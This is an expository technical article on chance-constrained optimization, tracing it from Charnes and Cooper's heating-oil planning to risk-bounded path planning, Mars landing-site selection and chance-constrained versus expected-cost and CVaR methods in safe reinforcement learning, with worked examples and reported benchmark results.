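# Chance-constrained optimization and its use in safe reinforcement learning

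## What a chance constraint is and why it was invented

A chance constraint requires a condition to hold with at least a stated probability. An electricity company might require that its generators cover peak demand in at least 95% of winters, or a robotics team that a delivery robot finish its route without a collision at least 99% of the time. Chance-constrained optimization searches for the decision with the lowest cost or highest reward that meets such a requirement. The operations researchers Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced the idea in the 1950s, and planners now use it in power systems, supply chains, finance and communications networks. Control engineers later adopted it to state safety requirements, as did researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error. Since 2025, researchers have also applied it to training language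 models.

### Heating oil at Standard Oil of New Jersey

Standard Oil of New Jersey had to plan the manufacture, storage and distribution of heating oil before anyone knew how cold the winter would be. Charnes and Cooper worked on the schedule with G. H. Symonds of the Esso Standard Oil Company. In *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (1958), the three also had to account for production shared among several refineries, by-products, storage limits and the minimum supplies that the company wanted to keep in hand.

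Their first model was a worst-case one, set up as a game against nature, as Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) recalled in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*. The planner picks the schedule whose worst outcome is least bad, as if an opponent had seen the schedule and then chosen the most damaging weather. The team limited what nature could do, which helped, but the solution still assumed a "clairvoyant malevolent competitor", which seemed to them a poor description of weather.

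The company's commitment to meet all demand, as the major supplier of a product of national importance, raised another problem. In a cold enough winter, demand would exceed what the company could deliver from its resources, and the team found several past occasions when this had happened. Extraordinary measures outside the company's control had then relieved the shortage. No schedule could always meet demand, so a model that required this had no solution.

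The team instead wanted a rule that would hold "almost all, but not all, the time". They replaced the hostile opponent with a joint probability distribution for demand, and they required the company to meet its commitment with a given probability. The solution determined which winters counted as exceptions, so the model did not need a list of them in advance.

A year after the heating-oil paper, *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) named the method and widened its search from fixed plans to decision rules. A fixed plan sets every month's production in the autumn, while a decision rule sets how production will respond to events, such as by refining more in January if December was cold than if it was mild. Charnes and Cooper proposed to find good rules by first working out the best probability distributions and then approximating them as closely as possible with rules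 of a prescribed form. By 1972, Charnes and colleagues could list forms ranging from constants through linear functions of past demand to any rule that uses only the information available at each stage. They also allowed "clairvoyant" rules that use future demand. Nobody can carry those out, but they give a bound on the best achievable result and a measure of what better information would be worth.

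### The general problem and a worked example

In modern notation, the planner chooses a decision x from a set X of permitted decisions so as to

minimize f(x) subject to Pr(F(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε.

Here f is the cost, ξ stands for everything random, and F measures how far the decision falls short, so a positive value means failure. The tolerance ε is the largest probability of failure the planner will accept. *Chance-constrained optimization under limited distributional information* (Küçükyavuz and Jiang, 2022) gives 0.05 or less as typical for cautious decision makers. The objective need not be a plain cost. *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (Charnes and Cooper, 1963) treats three kinds: the best expected value, the smallest variance, and the highest probability of reaching a target.

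The title of that paper names the most convenient way to solve such a problem. A deterministic equivalent is an ordinary constraint, without random quantities, that has the same solutions as the chance constraint. Suppose that demand for oil in one month follows a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, in whatever unit the company uses. The company wants the smallest stock s that covers demand with probability at least 1 − ε. Demand stays below s with exactly that probability when s lies z standard deviations above the mean, where z is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability 1 − ε. The chance constraint therefore becomes

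s ≥ 100 + 20z.

For 95% reliability, z is 1.645 and the company needs a stock of about 133. For 99% it needs 147, and for 99.9% it needs 162. Going from 95% to 99% takes 14 more units of oil and prevents four failures in every hundred months. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes another 15 units and prevents less than one. No stock is large enough for 100% reliability, because a normal distribution has no largest value.

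### One month or the whole winter

A company usually cares about more than one month. It can impose an individual chance constraint on each month, which limits the probability of failure in that month alone, or one joint chance constraint on the year, which limits the probability of failure in at least one month. The results are very different, even though the two constraints are worded similarly.

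Suppose demand in each of twelve months follows the distribution described above, independently of the other months, and ignore any oil left over from one month to the next. With a stock of 133, each month has a 95% chance of avoiding a shortage. The chance that all twelve months avoid one is 0.95^12, or 54%. A manager who takes "95% reliable" to mean a shortage once in twenty years will see shortages in nearly half of all years.

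To get 95% for the year, the company can divide the yearly tolerance of 5% equally among the months, which leaves about 0.42% for each and raises z to 2.64. The monthly stock goes up from 133 to about 153. This division is safe however the months depend on one another, because the probability that at least one month fails is at most the sum of the monthly failure probabilities. But it can require more stock than necessary if, for example, a cold December usually comes with a cold January, so that failures cluster in the same years. The company may also divide the tolerance unequally, allowing a higher failure probability in months when extra stock is expensive.

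### Why the general problem is hard

The heating-oil formula works because one random number enters one simple inequality. Most problems are not this simple, and *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints* (Nemirovski, 2012) describes chance-constrained problems as computationally intractable in general.

The probability can be slow to compute. Often the only way to check a plan is to simulate it many times, and smaller tolerances require more simulations. With ε = 0.001, a plan right at the limit fails in only about ten of ten thousand simulated winters, and the optimizer has to repeat the simulations for every plan it considers. Exact calculation isn't always practical either. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) gives the example of a single linear inequality whose coefficients are uniformly distributed in a box. No algorithm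 can compute its probability to high accuracy in a reasonable time, unless a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard turns out to be easy.

Even when the probability is easy to compute, the plans that satisfy a chance constraint often do not form a convex set. A set is convex if every point on the straight line between two of its points is also in the set. Optimizers work best on convex sets because, if the objective being minimized is also convex, a plan that no small change can improve is the best plan overall. In an example from Küçükyavuz and Jiang, two quantities must together cover two random requirements with probability at least 0.6, and the requirements take nine possible pairs of values. From the probabilities they list, setting the quantities at 0.75 and 1.25 succeeds with probability 0.66, and setting them at 0.5 and 1.5 succeeds with probability 0.70.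 The plan halfway between, at 0.625 and 1.375, succeeds with probability only 0.46, because its first quantity is too low for some pairs and its second is too low for others.

### Ways around the difficulty

**Log-concavity.** In 1971 Prékopa, in *Logarithmic concave measures with application to stochastic programming*, found conditions under which the trouble with the halfway plan cannot arise. Write p(x) for the probability that plan x succeeds. The function p is log-concave if, for any two plans x and y and any λ between 0 and 1,

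p(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≥ p(x)^λ · p(y)^(1 − λ).

If x and y both succeed with probability at least 1 − ε, the right-hand side is also at least 1 − ε, so every mixture of the two plans satisfies the constraint. Prékopa proved that this holds for a wide class of joint distributions, provided that the amounts supplied are concave (for example, linear) functions of the decision. The class includes normal distributions, whether or not the variables are correlated, so the twelve-month oil problem is convex even when cold months come in runs. The known conditions for convexity are narrower when coefficients are random, as with uncertain refinery yields, than when only demands are. Convexity does not make p easier to compute, and Nemirovski and Shapiro call the combination of a convex set and a computable probability a "rare commodity".

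**Convex upper bounds.** Their own proposal gives up exactness. The probability of failure is the average of an indicator, a function equal to 1 when F is positive and 0 otherwise, and the sudden jump in that function destroys convexity. Nemirovski and Shapiro replace it with a convex function ψ (psi) that never goes below zero, never decreases, equals 1 at zero and exceeds 1 to the right of zero. Such a function lies on or above the indicator everywhere, so for any positive scale t

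Pr(F(x, ξ) > 0) ≤ E[ψ(F(x, ξ)/t)],

where E stands for the average over the random quantities. Any plan that keeps the right-hand side at or below ε is certain to satisfy the chance constraint. If F is convex in the decision, the optimizer can choose t along with the plan and the whole problem remains convex.

The choice of ψ determines how cautious the plan is. The tightest choice is the larger of 0 and 1 + z, which turns the chance constraint into a limit on conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in a stated worst fraction of outcomes. The exponential function is looser, but averages of exponentials are easy to compute when the random inputs are independent and have well-behaved distributions. Nemirovski and Shapiro note that it is not obvious how to do the calculation efficiently for the tightest function, even in simple cases. The stocks of heating oil required for one month under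 each method are as follows.

| Required probability | Exact stock | Stock with the tightest convex bound | Stock with the exponential bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 133 | 141 | 149 |
| 99% | 147 | 153 | 161 |
| 99.9% | 162 | 167 | 174 |

A company that asks for a 95% chance of covering demand and uses the exponential bound covers it 99.3% of the time, and pays for 16 units of oil it did not need. That excess may be acceptable in a problem with hundreds of variables and no exact answer.

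**The scenario approach.** Both of these methods require detailed knowledge of the distribution. In *A new bound on the generalization rate of sampled convex programs*, Calafiore and Campi use samples instead. The planner draws N independent cases of the random quantities, such as N possible winters, and finds the cheapest plan that succeeds in all of them. If N is large enough, the plan will very probably succeed in nearly all other possible winters too, even though nothing enforces the constraint in them.

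Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give a simple bound on how many samples are enough. With n decision variables, it suffices that

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + n).

The bound contains two probabilities. The tolerance ε limits how often the finished plan fails. The number β (beta) is the chance that the sample was so unrepresentative that this limit does not hold. Because β enters through a logarithm, the planner can make it tiny without needing many more samples. Campi and colleagues designed a controller to suppress noise in a system whose parameters they knew only roughly. With three variables, ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, they needed 5,206 samples, and a standard solver handled the resulting problem easily.

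However, N grows in proportion to 1/ε, so a tolerance of one in a million would raise the same three-variable problem to about 52 million samples. Problems with many variables also need many samples. An earlier bound, which Nemirovski and Shapiro quote, required 285,063 samples for 200 variables, a tolerance of 0.01 and 99% confidence. The simpler formula reduces that to about 41,000, which is still a lot of constraints for a solver.

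The method can be more cautious than necessary, even on small problems. For a single monthly stock of oil with ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, the formula requires 962 sampled demands, and the plan must cover the largest of them, usually around 165. That is more than the company would need for 99.9% reliability. Küçükyavuz and Jiang review a less cautious variant, in which the optimizer may ignore a share ε of the samples. This variant needs a yes-or-no variable for each sample to record whether it is ignored, and with joint constraints the problem is again hard in general.

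The scenario guarantee also depends on the problem being convex and on the samples coming from the same distribution as the cases where the plan will be used. Training a neural network, as most modern reinforcement learning does, is not a convex problem.

### From decision rules to reinforcement learning

The decision rules of 1959 closely resemble policies in reinforcement learning. Researchers in that field usually describe the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each step brings a reward. In the oil problem, the state would be the month and the amount in the tanks, the action would be how much to refine, and the reward would be the month's profit. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. Its expected reward is the total reward the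 agent collects over a run, averaged over the possible random outcomes.

Charnes and Cooper assumed that the planner knew the distribution of demand. A reinforcement-learning agent usually starts without the probabilities of its MDP and learns by trial and error. It follows a policy, observes the rewards, and shifts the policy towards actions that turned out better than expected, often repeating this millions of times in simulation.

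The usual way to add safety to this scheme is the constrained MDP (CMDP). Each step now carries a cost c as well as a reward r, and the agent looks for the policy π that will

maximize E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ L,

where T is the number of steps and L is the limit on expected total cost. This constraint applies to an average over many runs, whereas a chance constraint limits the share of runs in which something goes wrong.

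## The case for limiting the probability of failure

Some failures, such as a lander coming down on a boulder or a car hitting a pedestrian, end the run and can't be offset by good performance in the rest of it. For tasks like these, supporters of chance constraints argue for controlling the probability that the whole run stays safe. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, object to limits on expected cost because a policy can meet one while violating safety in every run, provided that the violations stay small enough in total.

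Space missions already set limits on the probability of failure. Before each Mars Exploration Rover entered the atmosphere, ground operators checked whether its probability of landing safely was above a threshold (91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity) to decide whether to correct its course. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) gives these figures and argues that the people responsible for a mission usually want an explicit limit on the probability of failure. The simplest alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the system fails, but then the designer has to guess the size of the penalty and finds out only afterwards what failure rate it produces.

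### Dividing the tolerance along a path

Control engineers developed methods for vehicles first. *Chance-Constrained Optimal Path Planning With Obstacles* (Blackmore, Ono and Williams, 2011) describes how to plan a route for a vehicle, such as an aircraft, whose position is uncertain. The vehicle fails if it hits an obstacle or leaves a region the operator has marked out, and the probability of failure over the whole route must stay below a threshold. This joint constraint covers every obstacle at every time step, and nobody has a convenient formula for the probability of satisfying it.

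The planner therefore works with an upper bound, Boole's inequality. It is the same rule that made it safe to divide the oil company's yearly tolerance among the months:

Pr(at least one failure) ≤ Pr(failure at step 1) + … + Pr(failure at step T).

Each step has its own chance constraint, and the risks allowed at the steps must add up to no more than ε. When the vehicle's motion is linear and the disturbances are normally distributed, each constraint has a deterministic equivalent, like the one for heating oil, that keeps the planned position at least a certain number of standard deviations away from the obstacle.

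Obstacles also make the safe area non-convex. To avoid a triangular obstacle, the vehicle must be on the outer side of at least one of its three edges, and the planner has to choose an edge for each step. Once it has chosen, the remaining problem is convex. Blackmore and colleagues search through the choices by branch and bound, a method that discards a group of choices as soon as a bound shows that none of them can beat the best plan found so far.

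Some earlier methods gave every step an equal share of the allowed probability of failure. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) instead lets the optimizer choose the shares together with the path, an approach it calls risk allocation. Its example is a racing driver who must keep the probability of hitting a wall below 0.1%. Driving close to the wall saves time at the corner but not on the straight, so the driver should take most of the risk at the corner.

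Suppose the race has 50 steps. If each step gets an equal 0.002% share of the allowed failure probability, the margin must be 4.1 standard deviations everywhere. If the five steps at the corner get 0.018% each, the margin there shrinks to 3.6. The remaining 0.01% is split equally among the other 45 steps, which raises their margin to 4.6, but this barely hinders the driver on a straight road.

Boole's inequality gives the exact risk if failures never coincide, but overstates it when they overlap. In the worst case, where one failure always brings all the others, a plan that divides a 1% tolerance into 50 equal shares fails only 0.02% of the time. If failures are independent, the same plan fails just over 0.99% of the time. Ono and colleagues expect the bound to be nearly exact in most practical problems, because hitting an obstacle at one step doesn't usually imply hitting another later.

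The shares must add up to the tolerance for the whole mission. Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, warn that a controller can meet a risk limit at every step and still be too likely to fail over the mission, as the oil company could with its monthly limits. They also show that the problem can be solved exactly without Boole's inequality, but the planner must then include an entire function in the state, which makes the problem much harder.

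### Choosing a landing site on Mars

The space-exploration study by Ono and colleagues shows how a stricter tolerance can lengthen a rover's drive. The study simulated landings on real Martian terrain, a square two kilometres wide mapped at a resolution of one metre, with steep slopes and rocks marked as forbidden. The lander could correct its predicted landing point three times, by up to 3,000 metres, then 20, then 6, and each correction had a random error. The objective was to minimize the distance that the rover would have to drive after landing to visit a required number of scientific targets.

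Boole's inequality turns the joint constraint into a limit, ε, on the expected number of steps spent in forbidden states. The algorithm adds a penalty λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, for each such step. For any given λ, dynamic programming finds the best policy by working backwards from the last step. A higher penalty never makes the policy riskier, so the algorithm looks for the lowest λ that brings the expected number of forbidden steps down to ε. This search usually takes 10 to 30 rounds.

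| Tolerance | Bound on the plan's failure probability | Expected drive |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990% | 637.8 m |
| 0.1% | 0.016% | 644.8 m |
| 0.01% | 0.0094% | 645.5 m |

Reducing the tolerance a hundredfold added less than eight metres to the drive. The increase was small on this terrain because a slightly more distant landing site had far fewer rocks. The middle row also shows a weakness of the method. As λ rises, the best site switches abruptly from one scientific target to another, and no value of λ gives a risk of exactly 0.1%. The plan therefore leaves most of its tolerance unused, although the study's error bound implies that this could lengthen the drive by less than 0.7 metres.

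Ono and colleagues measured the failure rate on a separate path-planning problem, with 10,000 simulated runs for each tolerance. Plans with tolerances of 10%, 1% and 0.1% failed in 8.05%, 0.81% and 0.06% of runs. All three rates are below their limits but close enough that Boole's inequality does not look overly conservative here, though the last rate is based on only six failures.

### Learning from whole episodes

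These planners start with a model of their vehicle and its disturbances, which a reinforcement-learning agent usually lacks. In 2005, Peter Geibel and Fritz Wysotzki proposed an early algorithm for learning agents. According to the risk-allocation paper by Ono and colleagues, the algorithm learns in an MDP with a limit on the probability of entering an error state.

Chen and colleagues define safety over the whole episode, meaning one run of the task from start to finish. With s₁ to s_T as the states that the agent passes through, the policy must satisfy

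Pr(s₁, s₂, …, s_T are all safe) ≥ 1 − ε.

To train a neural network on this, they need the gradient of the probability, which is the direction in which to change the network's parameters so that the probability rises fastest. The same three researchers had derived it a year earlier in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Let G equal 1 if every state in an episode was safe and 0 otherwise. The probability of a safe episode is the average of G, and its gradient is

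E[G × (sum over all steps of ∇ log π(a|s))].

The term ∇ log π(a|s) is the change in the parameters that makes action a more likely in state s. After a safe episode, the formula therefore makes all of that episode's actions more likely. The agent doesn't need to know the MDP's probabilities, because these don't depend on the policy's parameters and so drop out of the derivation.

A drawback of the rule is that G is zero after an unsafe episode, so the agent learns nothing about safety from it, even if only the last of its 100 steps was unsafe. Early in training, when nearly every episode may be unsafe, almost all of the experience is wasted.

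In the 2023 paper, Chen and colleagues therefore split G at each step into two factors. One records whether the episode has been safe so far. The other is the probability that it will stay safe, given the current state and action, which a separate model learns to estimate from experience. An episode that fails at step 60 now provides information about the actions before the failure, and an action that made a crash likely gets little weight. They prove that the new weights vary less than the old ones, but they do not prove this for the full gradient. A bad estimate of future safety would also push the policy in the wrong direction.

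The agent still has to balance safety against reward. It maximizes expected reward plus λ times the probability of a safe episode, and it adjusts λ after each episode:

λ ← λ − η(G − (1 − ε)), but never below zero,

where η is a small step size. With ε = 0.05, a safe episode lowers λ by 0.05η and an unsafe one raises it by 0.95η. The two changes cancel out when one episode in twenty is unsafe, which is exactly the tolerance. The proof that this works covers the average safety of the successive policies, not the safety of the last one. It also assumes that the agent nearly solves the reward problem before each change in λ, whereas in the experiments it took a single gradient step.

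### How much an expected-cost limit gives away

Chen and colleagues also compare their constraint with a CMDP in which each unsafe step has a cost of 1. Suppose episodes last 100 steps and the expected share of unsafe steps is limited to 5%. A policy that takes five unsafe steps in every episode meets this limit, even though no episode is safe.

A tighter limit on the average number of unsafe steps can guarantee that most episodes are entirely safe. If the agent may average only 0.05 unsafe steps per episode, or 0.05% of all steps, then by Boole's inequality at least 95% of episodes are entirely safe. But this limit may be much stricter than necessary. If an agent that enters a forbidden area typically stays there for 20 steps, the limit allows only one unsafe episode in 400, although the designer was willing to accept one in 20.

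The chance constraint lies between the two limits. Every policy that meets the tight limit satisfies it, and every policy that satisfies it also meets the loose one. Chen and colleagues use this to bound the reward that a designer gives up by using the tight limit instead. If R_tight and R_chance are the best expected rewards under the two constraints, then

R_tight ≤ R_chance ≤ R_tight + λ* × ε × (T − 1)/T.

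Here λ* is the Lagrange multiplier of the tight problem, the rate at which the best reward rises as the limit on unsafe steps loosens. The remaining factors multiply to give the difference between the tight limit and the loose one. With λ* = 20, ε = 0.05 and 100 steps, the designer gives up at most 0.99 units of reward.

The result assumes that the policy can take any form. For large neural networks, it holds with an extra error that shrinks as the network grows. The theorem leaves open the possibility that chance constraints offer no better trade-off, although Chen and colleagues present it as showing that they do. Experiments are needed to determine whether there is a worthwhile gain.

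### Results in simulation

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches by training agents to cross a square with five obstacles. They used a range of fixed penalties on either unsafe steps or unsafe episodes, and tested each policy in 500 episodes. At the same level of safety, the agents penalized for unsafe episodes generally earned more reward.

Another experiment used a simulated lunar lander that had to keep its speed below 0.9 throughout the descent. Chen and colleagues set the safety target at 95%, trained each method ten times and tested each resulting policy on 200 landings.

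| Training method | Landings that stayed below the speed limit |
|---|---|
| Reward only | 84.3% |
| Expected-cost limit | 89.0% |
| Chance constraint, simple gradient | 93.3% |
| Chance constraint, with estimate of future safety | 95.3% |

Only the last method reached the target, and its reward was close to that of the agent trained on reward alone. The comparison may overstate its advantage, though. If the 95% target for the expected-cost method referred to steps, that method was solving an easier problem, which did not require 95% of landings to be safe.

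Results on two navigation tasks from Safety Gym, a standard set of tests, are mixed. With a simulated car, the chance-constrained agent earned a reward of 14.6, against 7.9 for the expected-cost agent, and its safety score was 99.1%, against 89.4%. With a simpler robot, the rewards were 6.8 and 5.6, but both varied by about six between runs, so the difference means little. The safety scores are also hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues evaluated ten policies five times each. If each evaluation was one episode, the share of safe episodes would be a multiple of 2%. The car scores are not, so they may measure the share of safe steps instead.

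The gain can be larger when Boole's inequality greatly overestimates the probability of failure. *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System* (Peng, Mu and colleagues, 2020) trained a simulated car to follow another closely while staying at least two metres behind it for 80 steps. The method estimates the probability of a safe run from thousands of simulated runs, and stops pushing for more safety once the target is met. With a 90% target, it produced a policy that was safe in 90.3% of runs and earned a reward of 50.2. A conventional controller that used Boole's inequality was safe in 99.4% of runs and earned 43.5. The inequality overestimates the risk in this task because it adds up the probability of being too close at each step, and a car that gets too close is likely to stay too close for several steps.

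The advantage nearly disappeared at a target of 99.9%. The policy of Peng and colleagues earned 44.0 and was safe 99.88% of the time, slightly below its target. A fixed penalty of 20 earned 43.1 with no recorded failures, but with a penalty of 10, only 0.18% of runs were safe. This is good evidence for the complaint about penalties, because a designer who had tried only those two values would have seen almost perfect safety or almost none, and would not have known how to get 90%.

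All of these learning experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and use small simulated tasks. They support the claim that an agent can learn to keep the share of unsafe episodes within a limit of around 5% or 10%. They provide much less evidence about tolerances such as one in a million, where an agent would rarely see the failures it must learn to avoid.

### Violations during training

A policy that is safe at the end of training may have been unsafe during it. In the obstacle experiment, Chen and colleagues started λ at zero, so the agent began with no reason to avoid obstacles, and only unsafe episodes could increase it. Even if the agent had kept exactly to its 5% tolerance from the start, 250,000 training episodes would have included 12,500 unsafe ones. These are harmless in a simulator but would be unacceptable for a real vehicle, and a simulator may not reproduce the real world well enough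 to do all the training there.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control* (Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues, 2021) applies chance constraints to the training itself. Model predictive control plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. Here it serves as a guide for the learning agent. At each step, the agent proposes a probability distribution over actions. The guide looks for the closest distribution that keeps the predicted states safe with high probability over the next 15 steps and leads to a region where the system can remain safe indefinitely. The agent loses reward in proportion to the size of the correction, so it learns to propose actions that need no correction. In theory, a perfectly trained agent no longer needs the guide.

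In a simulation of a small drone, this method produced no violations in a million training steps, and the trained policy kept the drone in the air even without the guide. But the guide had an exact linear model of the drone, which most reinforcement-learning agents lack. Pfrommer and colleagues also gave the guide safe regions slightly smaller than the true ones, as a buffer.

The formal guarantee is far weaker than the observed result. It limits the expected share of unsafe steps to ε, which was set at 1% and would have permitted 10,000 violations in the million steps. Using Boole's inequality to guarantee that 95% of the 250-step episodes were safe would require a tolerance of 0.02% per step.

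*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that does not need a model of the system. The agent learns to estimate its future safety and may take more risk while the estimate is above the target. When the estimate falls below the target, a safeguard changes the agent's actions until they lead back towards safety. Chen, Zhao and colleagues report almost no violations during simulated training. In two tasks with real robots, the method reduced violations by 65% compared with existing methods and raised the success rate by 30%. But the safeguard depends on an estimate that the agent learns by trial and error, so it is likely to be least reliable early in training, before the agent has learned which states are dangerous.

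## The case for limiting or pricing expected harm

Once a run has failed, a chance constraint gives no reason to prevent further harm. A car that scrapes a wall once, one that scrapes it fifty times, and one that hits a pedestrian each count as one failed run. Critics have instead proposed limiting the expected harm, limiting the average harm in the worst cases, or adding a penalty for harm to the objective.

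### Limiting the expected cost

The constrained MDP, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, limits the expected total cost of a run. Its main advantage is that expected costs add up over steps, even when the steps depend on one another. Write x(s, a) for the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s during a run. Then

expected reward = Σ r(s, a) x(s, a) and expected cost = Σ c(s, a) x(s, a),

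where the sums cover all states and actions. Both are linear in x. The frequencies must also balance, because the agent acts in a state exactly as often as it starts or arrives there, and these conditions are linear too if the designer knows the MDP's probabilities. Finding the best policy is then a linear program, one of the easiest kinds of optimization problem. In each state, the resulting policy chooses actions in proportion to their frequencies.

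The probability that a run fails depends on whether any step failed, not on how many did, so it is not a sum of this kind. A designer can get round this by adding a yes-or-no variable to the state that records whether the run has already failed, and assigning a cost of 1 to the first failure only. The expected total cost then equals the probability of failure. Ono, El Chamie and colleagues (2016), in *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, likewise write a chance constraint as a limit on an expected cost that is 0 for a safe run and 1 for a failed one. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether every failed run should have the same cost.

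Linear programming works only for MDPs with known probabilities and a manageable number of states. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) extended expected-cost limits to neural network policies, with the aim that every policy during training, not only the last one, would meet the limit or come close to meeting it. At each update, the algorithm uses runs of the current policy to predict how a change would affect reward and cost. It picks the change with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost stays within the limit. The predictions are accurate only near the current policy, so the algorithm also caps the average change in the policy's action probabilities.

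If h is that cap, the expected cost after an update exceeds the limit by at most

√(2h) × γ × A / (1 − γ)².

The discount factor γ is below 1 and reduces the weight of later costs. A is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from following the new policy for one step. With γ = 0.99, h = 0.01 and A = 1, the bound allows an excess of 1,400. An agent that incurs a cost of 1 at every step has a discounted total of only 100, so at these settings the bound guarantees nothing, and evidence that the method works has to come from experiments.

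### Safety Gym and the record since 2019

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a common set of tasks in which simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced the tasks in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They also proposed constrained learning as the standard form of safe exploration, where safe exploration means learning by trial and error without unacceptable accidents.

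Ray and colleagues argue that designers should specify safety separately from the task. Like the supporters of chance constraints, they object to fixed penalties because a designer cannot tell beforehand how safe the resulting policy will be. Safety requirements also tend to have a point beyond which reducing cost further brings little benefit, and a constraint can represent that point as a threshold. Ray and colleagues expect cost functions to carry over between tasks, since a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building.

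One objection is that a mistaken cost function makes an agent unsafe just as a mistaken reward function does, so constraints only move the problem from the reward function to the cost function. Ray and colleagues answer that designers can learn cost functions from human data, as they already do with reward functions. They conjecture that keeping costs separate from rewards makes the safety part easier to learn, but their experiments did not test this.

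None of these arguments is a reason to prefer expected costs to probabilities. Ray and colleagues mention chance constraints and CVaR as other forms of constraint, and simply chose expected cost for their experiments. They trained three kinds of robot on 18 tasks, with episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of 25 on the average number of unsafe steps. PPO and TRPO in the table are two standard learning algorithms, and the scores are relative to PPO without a constraint.

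| Training method | Reward | Excess over the cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 |

Constrained Policy Optimization exceeded the limit on nearly every task, although Achiam and colleagues had found that it stayed within the limit on easier ones. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors. The simpler multiplier methods came close to the limit but lost at least two thirds of the reward, and almost all of it with a four-legged robot. Ray and colleagues tuned each method by hand and trained it only three times per task, so the ranking of the two multiplier methods is weak evidence of which is better.

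Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, compared seven safe-learning methods on eight simulated tasks, training each run for 500 million steps. No method was best across the tasks, and learning safe behavior from camera images remains largely unsolved. *CSPO* (2026) presents a newer method that adapts to stricter cost limits on a navigation task. Expected cost is still the usual constraint. Tomilin and colleagues call it the most widely adopted, and both *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) and *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) start from it.

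However, a policy can have a low average cost and still cause severe harm in a few episodes. In the CRAX tests, a policy counts as safe if its average cost over 128 episodes is below 25. A policy with zero cost in 124 episodes and a cost of 750 in each of the other four would pass, with an average of 23.4.

### Limiting the worst outcomes

A chance constraint can also favor the more dangerous of two plans. Suppose the total cost of a run may exceed 10 with a probability of at most 5%. Plan A has a cost of 11 in 6% of runs, plan B has a cost of 1,000 in 4% of runs, and both have zero cost otherwise. Only plan B satisfies the constraint, although its expected cost is 40 and plan A's is 0.66.

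Conditional value-at-risk takes severity into account. For a random cost Z and a tail fraction ε, it is

CVaR(Z) = min over ν of { ν + (1/ε) × E[max(Z − ν, 0)] }.

The best choice of ν is the value-at-risk, the threshold where the worst fraction ε of outcomes begins. The second term adds the average amount by which those outcomes exceed it. With ε = 5%, plan A has a CVaR of 11. Plan B has a CVaR of 800, because its worst 5% of runs are the 4% of all runs that cost 1,000 and another 1% that cost nothing. Any limit between 11 and 800 allows plan A and excludes plan B. A CVaR limit of 10 would exclude both. It would also guarantee the original chance constraint, because CVaR is one of the convex bounds described earlier, and the tightest of them.

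*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) presents learning algorithms for both kinds of limit. Under the chance constraint, every run that reaches the cost limit receives the same extra penalty, λ. Under the CVaR limit, a run with cost J above ν receives a penalty of λ(J − ν)/ε, so the worst runs have the most influence on the policy. The algorithm learns ν, the policy and λ together, adjusting ν fastest and λ slowest. Chow and colleagues prove that both versions converge to a locally optimal policy, meaning one that no small change can improve.

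They tested the algorithms on a buyer who must purchase a good within 20 steps. At each step the price doubles with probability 65% and otherwise halves, and waiting costs a little. The limit on cost was 3 and the tail fraction was 5%. These are the results for the algorithms that learn with the help of a running estimate of future cost:

| Training | Average cost | Value-at-risk | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
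| No risk limit | 1.11 | 3.22 | 3.33 |
| Chance constraint | 1.82 | 2.30 | 4.01 |
| CVaR limit | 1.34 | 1.29 | 2.21 |

The chance-constrained buyer met the limit, but its worst 5% of purchases were more expensive than those of the buyer with no risk limit. This was partly a failure of training. The chance-constrained algorithm missed the best policy available to it, since the CVaR policy also satisfies the chance constraint and has a lower average cost. With a second family of algorithms, which learn only from complete runs, the two constraints gave almost the same result, with CVaRs of 2.06 and 2.00, so a chance constraint does not always produce the terrible tail it permits.

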